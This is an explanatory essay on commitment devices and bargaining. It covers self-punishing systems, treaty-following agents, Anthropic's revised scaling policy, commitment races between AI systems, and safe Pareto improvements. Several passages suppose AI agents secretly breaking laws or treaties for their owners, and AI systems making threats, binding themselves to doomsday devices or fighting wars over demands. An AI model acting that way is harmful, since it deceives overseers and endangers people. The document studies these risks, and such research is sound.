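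Joint design protects better against secret bias than against open seizure. The enforcer needs energy, chips and repairs, and a side that controlled these supplies could wait until it was far ahead and then cut them off. The temptation to do this, like the temptation to break the pact itself, depends on how much that side would lose if the attempt failed. The enforcer might also have the wrong aims and be too strong for the two sides to stop.

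The two sides could come to depend on each other instead of building a separate enforcer. Forethought points to the European Union, whose early members gradually merged functions such as trade policy and competition regulation, partly to make conflict less thinkable. It also mentions a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. A side that broke away would lose the shared functions, so merging increases L. The effect disappears if one side can secretly build replacements or has all the shared facilities on its territory.

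### Systems that punish their owner

A party could also install a system that damages the party's own resources if it breaks the agreement. Forethought suggests that each side place the terms of the deal in an AI-controlled system of this kind and let the other side inspect it. Suppose the system would destroy 60% of whatever its owner held at the time of a breach. A winner that tried to keep all 10,000 units would be left with 4,000, fewer than the 5,000 it would have had by sharing. Unlike escrow, this works with wealth that doesn't exist when the parties sign.

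The winner will want to switch the system off before breaking the agreement, and would gain up to 5,000 units if it succeeded. If switching it off required the loser's consent, the winner might be able to buy that consent, since the loser would gain nothing from destroying the resources. The other side also has to know that the system will act against its owner. Forethought calls this the same worry about observability "one layer removed".

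Simple devices are easier to verify than intelligent ones, but they handle complicated terms and unexpected events poorly. Leskelä gives the example of automatic nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that sensor readings could trigger with very little human involvement, but told outsiders little about it, which defeated much of its purpose as a deterrent. Nuclear deterrence has also led to accidental near-launches, some caused by unusual weather. A self-punishing system with a 1% chance of misfiring each year would have about an 18% chance of misfiring at least once in 20 years.

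### Agents that act for a party

The mechanisms described so far all penalise the party that signed the agreement. But companies and states act through agents, and O'Keefe argues that a party's promise is worth little if its AI agents are free to break the law on its behalf. In his example, two leading developers consider sharing their profits if both adopt common safety measures. One might deploy an agent that secretly earns money elsewhere and sends it straight to its shareholders. The other developer could then win in court and still find little to collect. It would probably expect this and refuse the deal.

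O'Keefe and others propose "law-following" AI agents, which obey their principals except where this would mean breaking the law. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states, whose agents would refuse to violate a designated treaty. It argues that loyal but lawless agents would make treaties harder to trust even when a government meant to comply. Human officials may fear prosecution or losing their careers, and they sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. An AI agent might have no such fears, and might neither refuse the orders nor leak them. If it broke the treaty on its own initiative, other states could not easily tell that nobody had ordered it to.

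A state could not use a treaty-following agent to break the treaty, so no penalty would be needed to deter it from doing so. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable and reduce the need for intrusive inspections. But a state could keep a second set of agents without the restriction, or retrain the first set after gaining a lead over other states. Other states would need to keep checking which agents it used. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes holding the state responsible for what its agents do, and describes legal personhood for the agents as superfluous and possibly counterproductive.

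*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that under present law, humans and AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. It proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small, mutually beneficial trades over time, which would give both a reason to keep the peace. One objection is that humans would control the courts and could withdraw these rights. A commentary from LawAI argues that humans cannot credibly promise to respect rights that protect AI wellbeing, especially as AI capabilities improve, and the same doubt applies to contract rights. Humans would at least profit from contracts, so they would have some reason to keep honouring them. But either side could lose this incentive if it became able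 to take everything, even if it had been honest in the small early trades.

### A pledge without an enforcer

The AI developer Anthropic made a similar conditional promise without giving anyone the power to enforce it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It kept the existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published list of nonbinding safety goals.

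Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund identify a collective action problem as the main justification. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead.

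In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives his personal view that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, because it is hard to know years ahead which commitments will reduce risk. He also describes enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but any penalty that depends on a party's judgement of itself will create the same pressure.

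The old policy was also less binding than it looked. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly than it had.

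Critics object that people relied on that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke important promises and made future coordination harder, both among developers and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable even if breaking it was the right decision.

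Williams and Freund criticised the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic will mostly be judging its own progress.

Whether Anthropic reneged depends on what it had promised. The written policy allowed it to make changes without anyone's consent, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July of that year. People who relied on the stronger assurances from employees have a better case that it broke its word. Either way, Anthropic had pledged nothing that it would forfeit. The main penalty was a loss of trust, which the company accepted before it was ever required to pause.

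A deposit would have been hard to design. An outside judge would have had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic's own tests often couldn't settle, and the deposit would have had to be worth more to the company than staying at the frontier. Developers would lose less by pausing under a pact in which each paused only if the others did. But Karnofsky doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A deposit could help those companies keep an agreement only if they already wanted one.

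## Harmful commitments and room to renegotiate

A commitment device can bind an agent to a demand or a threat as firmly as to a promise. Schelling's house buyer bound himself to his price with a $5,000 bet, and the sale would have fallen through if the seller had made a similar bet. Better devices help parties keep a bargain, but they can also make one harder to reach.

### Two sides that each demand 70

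Suppose two sides must divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each can commit to accepting no less than 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible sides split the units evenly. A flexible side facing a committed one accepts 30, because 30 is better than nothing.

| | Second side stays flexible | Second side commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **First side stays flexible** | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
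| **First side commits to 70** | 70 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

A side gets 70 units if it commits first and can show that it has. If a side can't see whether the other has committed and puts the chance at q, committing is worth 70(1 − q) and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − q) + 30q. Committing is better whenever q is below 40%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits 40% of the time, so both commit and clash 16% of the time. Each side averages 42 units, instead of the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible.

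DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how two AI systems could clash in this way. Each binds a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and the other can verify this only after a delay. A shorter delay makes a clash much less likely. Suppose each side becomes able to commit at a random moment within ten days, and verification takes one day. If each commits as soon as it can, unless it has already seen the other's commitment, the chance of a clash is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both hurry and the ten days shrink to two, the chance is 75%. If they keep to ten days but verification takes only an hour, it is under 1%.

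### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may rush into such clashes before they have thought enough. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. It has five steps:

1. A consequentialist will threaten another agent if it expects that agent to give in and not retaliate.
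2. A consequentialist will also give in to a credible threat, unless it cares enough about its reputation to resist.
3. An agent that commits early can therefore control consequentialists that learn of its commitment before making their own.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, although it would choose more wisely if it first learned more.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make commitments that are disastrous in combination.

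Whether a commitment is early depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that predicts a commitment may therefore give in to it before anyone has made it. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to become updateless early too.

In his example, two AI systems modify themselves to punish bullies and meet many years later. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, but the system that uses the Nash solution can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that system 33.3 and the other 66.7. Each demands what its own standard gives it, so their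 demands add up to 116.7 and they go to war, each believing it is resisting a bully.

But an agent does not have to give in to every credible demand. The second system could accept the demand for 66.7 units with a probability of just under 75%. The first would then expect slightly less than 50, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than the second considers fair. If it asked anyway, they would fight only about a quarter of the time. A system with this policy is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because it sometimes turns down 33.3 units and gets nothing. The policy deters the first system only if that system learns of it before committing.

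Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of being first would push even capable systems to commit sooner than is good for them collectively, when they may not yet be wise enough to foresee the danger and choose better commitments. He also responds to the objection that threats and damaging fights are rather rare among people today. An AI system, he argues, could adopt a devastating commitment just by changing its code, might be hard for others to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. People also do fight, especially where no authority can stop them.

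He considers one more objection, that a system rash enough to join such a race would also fall for other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. His replies show that commitment races are possible, though he says he isn't certain they are a big problem. His point about code also depends on other agents being able to check it. Neural networks are hard to inspect, which makes their threats less credible as well as their promises.

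### Why better commitment strengthens threats

Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she could not make herself carry it out.

Suppose one agent can destroy 40 of another's units at a cost of 10 to itself, and demands 30 units not to. Without a commitment device, the target can refuse, since carrying out the threat would cost the first agent 10 and gain it nothing. If the first agent has visibly bound itself to carry out the threat, the target does better to pay 30 than to lose 40. Making the threat is worthwhile if the target is more than 25% likely to pay.

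The target can protect itself by committing never to pay, provided the other agent sees this in time. If each commits before learning what the other has done, they destroy 50 units between them. Even a successful threat creates no surplus, because it only moves 30 units from one agent to the other. A binding promise, by contrast, can make possible a deal that benefits both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, although it could also help agents verify cooperative ones.

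### Partial commitments and closed channels

In the demand game, each side can only commit fully or stay flexible. DiGiovanni's model, published in June 2026, gives two AI agents, Alice and Bob, more options. It splits their interaction into two phases at time T, the first time when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. As in program games, each program can respond to the other.

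After T, they bargain. Each credibly reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. They either agree on compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible ones and take their outside options. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will eventually accept, and otherwise refuse anything below half.

At any time before T, each agent can commit to some limits on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The commitments can be partial. For example, Alice might hand later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory but chooses the terms itself. This lets her rule out some bad behaviour early without fixing a demand before she understands the situation.

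An agent that isn't ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of another agent's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob may try to commit to a high demand first, which is only worthwhile if he expects to influence her. If she makes sure she can't learn of his commitment, he has no reason to make it. But Bob may close his channel too, and each may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

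DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. If each side in the demand game thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other will commit, each expects 56 units from committing and 46 from staying flexible, so both commit and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, and in a one-off bargain neither gets a chance to correct those beliefs.

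The model is a framework for thinking about such cases, so it doesn't predict how often they will occur. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the developers who train the agents.

### Keeping the demand but softening the clash

Agents that can't be relied on to make compatible demands might still agree to make a clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, considered parties that leave their bargaining to representatives. They asked whether the parties could change the representatives' instructions so that everyone was sure to do at least as well as before, without estimating how the representatives would play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

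For example, two countries could keep their incompatible claims to a territory but settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would. As in Powell's example of claimants who draw lots, this works only if the loser can't go to war after the draw.

A surrogate goal gives similar protection against threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something the agent itself doesn't, such as whether a meaningless file is deleted. The successor gives in to threats against the file as often as it would to threats to destroy 40 units. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the threatener than destroying the units, it will threaten the file instead. If the successor then refuses and the threatener deletes the file, the original agent loses nothing it values.

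DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, applied the idea to programs that read each other. A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with ones that are better for at least one player and worse for neither. It works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it runs its default program.
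2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise it plays its part in the default outcome.

In the demand game, both programs might demand 70 by default but settle for 30 units each if their demands clash. Each would still get 70 from a flexible opponent, so neither gives up bargaining power by being willing to renegotiate.

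Even a modest improvement can matter. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under their renegotiation programs, both agents keep their demands but agree that if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using such a device.

Each player has a reason to use a renegotiation program if it believes others won't punish it for doing so. If the players' renegotiation rules match, both do at least as well as before; otherwise nothing changes. But one player's rule might replace a clash with a 70–30 split and the other's with a 30–70 split, so their original disagreement can carry over to the choice of rule.

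### The guaranteed payoff

To deal with this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome from the overlap. Each player can add outcomes that improve on a clash but give the other no more than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The other player shouldn't gain by bargaining harder to reach these outcomes, because it could get at least as much by conceding.

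If both players do this, each is guaranteed at least its own lowest payoff in any efficient outcome of the original game. The result requires that:

- the players choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs perfectly
- each believes that the other won't respond to the added outcomes by accepting fewer of the rest
- a player that would do equally well with a larger or smaller set chooses the larger one
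- adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one already selected never leaves either player worse off

If the two sides in the demand game can divide the 100 units in any way, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, because one side could get everything. The guarantee is then worth nothing, since a clash also gives each side zero. It rises to 30 each only if no efficient division gives either side less than 30, as would be the case if the only possible divisions were 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70. After a clash, the two sides could then hold a lottery with a 60% chance of an even split and a 40% chance of nothing, which is worth 30 to each.

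The guarantee is more useful when a clash is worse than giving up everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation but not every lesser conflict.

DiGiovanni acknowledges in the agenda that the published procedure has a flaw. It offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks the procedure should offer the fallback only to opponents that don't do this, but still needs to confirm formally that this fix works. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold even if the players don't commit independently, though this also needs checking.

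### When a fallback raises demands

Suppose both sides now expect 30 units each from a clash instead of nothing. If they make the same demands as before, they still clash 16% of the time, and each side's average rises from 42 to 46.8. But a side that demands 70 now gets 70 from a flexible opponent and 30 from a committed one, while a flexible side gets 50 from a flexible opponent and 30 from a committed one. Demanding 70 is therefore never worse than staying flexible. If both sides always demand 70, they always clash, and each gets 30.

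The fallback saves 60 of the 100 units in every clash, so it helps only if clashes become no more than two and a half times as common. A smaller fallback doesn't solve the problem. If it is worth 10 to each side, then in the symmetric equilibrium each side commits half the time and averages 40 units, still less than the 42 it gets with no fallback. In this equilibrium, every improvement in the fallback leaves both sides worse off.

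DiGiovanni compares this effect to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Each side will therefore want to know that the other isn't demanding more because of the fallback. One test is whether an agent makes the same demand it would make if its counterpart didn't take part in the arrangement. An agent could pass this test by demanding 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. Some researchers think agents must also keep to the demand they would have made with that knowledge, but DiGiovanni says the precise argument for this is less clear.

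The calculation for the demand game also assumes that each side correctly judges how often the other commits. If each side would lose 1,000 units in a clash, then in equilibrium each commits less than 2% of the time and averages 49.6 units. A fallback that reduced the loss to zero would lower the average to 42. But both sides do better with the fallback if the chance that they both misjudge the situation and commit is more than about 0.8%. The case for a fallback is therefore strongest when a clash would be catastrophic and the parties know little about each other.

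### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

A well-meant rule can prevent an AI system from using a fallback later. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case, but it would need very careful limits.

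Forethought raises a broader worry that people who make early agreements may give something up before they understand its value. Someone who sells a claim to future resources because he can't imagine needing them may later realise that the decision was a mistake even given what he could have known then, unlike someone who loses a sensible bet.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they almost immediately sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought warns that such mistakes would be even harder to reverse if people could no longer earn back lost wealth through work.

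Waiting also has a downside, because the surplus from sharing power shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. Forethought therefore considers ways to limit early agreements, and concludes that allowing some of them with safeguards is much better than allowing none. One safeguard is to test whether people understand a deal before letting them sign it, but any test would exclude some people with good reasons to sign, and people would disagree about how strict it should be.

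### Fixed terms and reviews

An agreement could cover only the resources that people will probably be able to use within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Forethought cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which allowed for a review after three decades. One reason for the review was that the signatories couldn't yet tell what the continent's resources would be worth to them, and Forethought suggests they might not have agreed without it.

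A fixed term gives both sides a reason to strengthen their bargaining positions before it ends. Suppose two sides share 100 units equally in every round and would get 10 each without an agreement. Shortly before the term ends, each can spend 10 units to raise its outside option to 40. If only one does, Nash's rule gives it 65 units and the other 35 in each round of the next term. If both do, they still get 50 each and have wasted 20 units between them.

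The advantage of 15 units per round lasts for the whole next term, so a side would spend up to 150 units to gain it for ten rounds, ignoring discounting. Shorter terms make winning each race less valuable but make races more frequent. Forethought adds that the prospect of a race could make the original agreement unravel before it expires. Even without a race, one side may happen to be stronger when the term ends, and the new agreement will then lose much of the insurance that made the first one attractive.

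A review is safer than an expiry date if the old terms stay in force until both sides accept new ones. A stronger side would then have to threaten to break the agreement instead of waiting for it to end. But the side that benefits from an outdated term could refuse to correct it.

### Caps and voiding clauses

Forethought also suggests capping what people can promise, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This limits the damage from a bad decision but also the gains from a good one. In Annie and Bob's deal, Annie could promise only 1 of her 10 units if resources turned out to be scarce, and Bob would give at most about 9 of his 100 in return. Her expected gain would fall from 11 units to about 4.

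The same cap would do surprisingly little harm to the pact to share power. The winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would have 1,001. With the logarithmic utilities used earlier, the pact would be worth

0.5 × 3.95 + 0.5 × 3.00 ≈ 3.48

to each side, compared with 3.70 for equal shares and 2 for the gamble. It would keep about 87% of the gain, because the first units matter most to the loser. The winner would also have less reason to break the agreement, since doing so would raise its utility by only about 0.05 instead of 0.30. A small promise may therefore be better than a large one if enforcement is weak.

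A voiding clause could cancel a deal if it later became clear that one party had badly misjudged the terms, given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but rarely because of poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether the deal was ill-conceived.

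Whoever has to pay will always have a reason to claim that signing was a mistake. Suppose the winner of the race for power asks the model to cancel the pact, and the model wrongly does so with probability v. The pact is then worth 3.70 − 1.70v to each side at the start. An error rate of 10% would lower its value only to 3.53, but a model that the winner controlled could lower it to 2. Before either side knows who will win, the parties therefore need to agree on the standard for cancellation, which date's evidence counts and which model to use.

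### How much renegotiation a promise can survive

Renegotiation saves surplus after an agreement has gone wrong. But a party deciding whether to break an agreement will take into account how much of its punishment the others will later agree to cancel. If it expects them to cancel a fraction ρ of the penalty, the condition for keeping the agreement becomes

g ≤ (1 − ρ)(δL + S),

where g is the immediate gain from a breach, L is the later loss and S is the stake.

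In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no stake and a discount factor of 0.9, a player gains 2 units from a breach and loses 18 if the other player responds with permanent defection. Cooperation survives as long as the players expect to cancel no more than 89% of that punishment. If the discount factor is 0.6, the punishment takes away only 3 units, so they can cancel at most a third of it. Punishments that benefit the injured party, such as a round of penance, keep the share that players expect to cancel low.

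The same expectation weakens threats, so room to renegotiate can protect victims as well as encourage cheating. The agent facing a demand for 30 units will refuse if it believes the threatener is more than 25% likely to relent, because its expected loss from refusing is then less than 30.

Parties could try to get both benefits by making their commitments conditional. A side could commit to demanding 70 but back down if the other side has also committed. This would prevent the clash, but an opponent that knew about the condition could commit to 70 unconditionally and get it. DiGiovanni points out that an AI system that foresees this may keep its demand unconditional, and two systems that reason this way can still clash.
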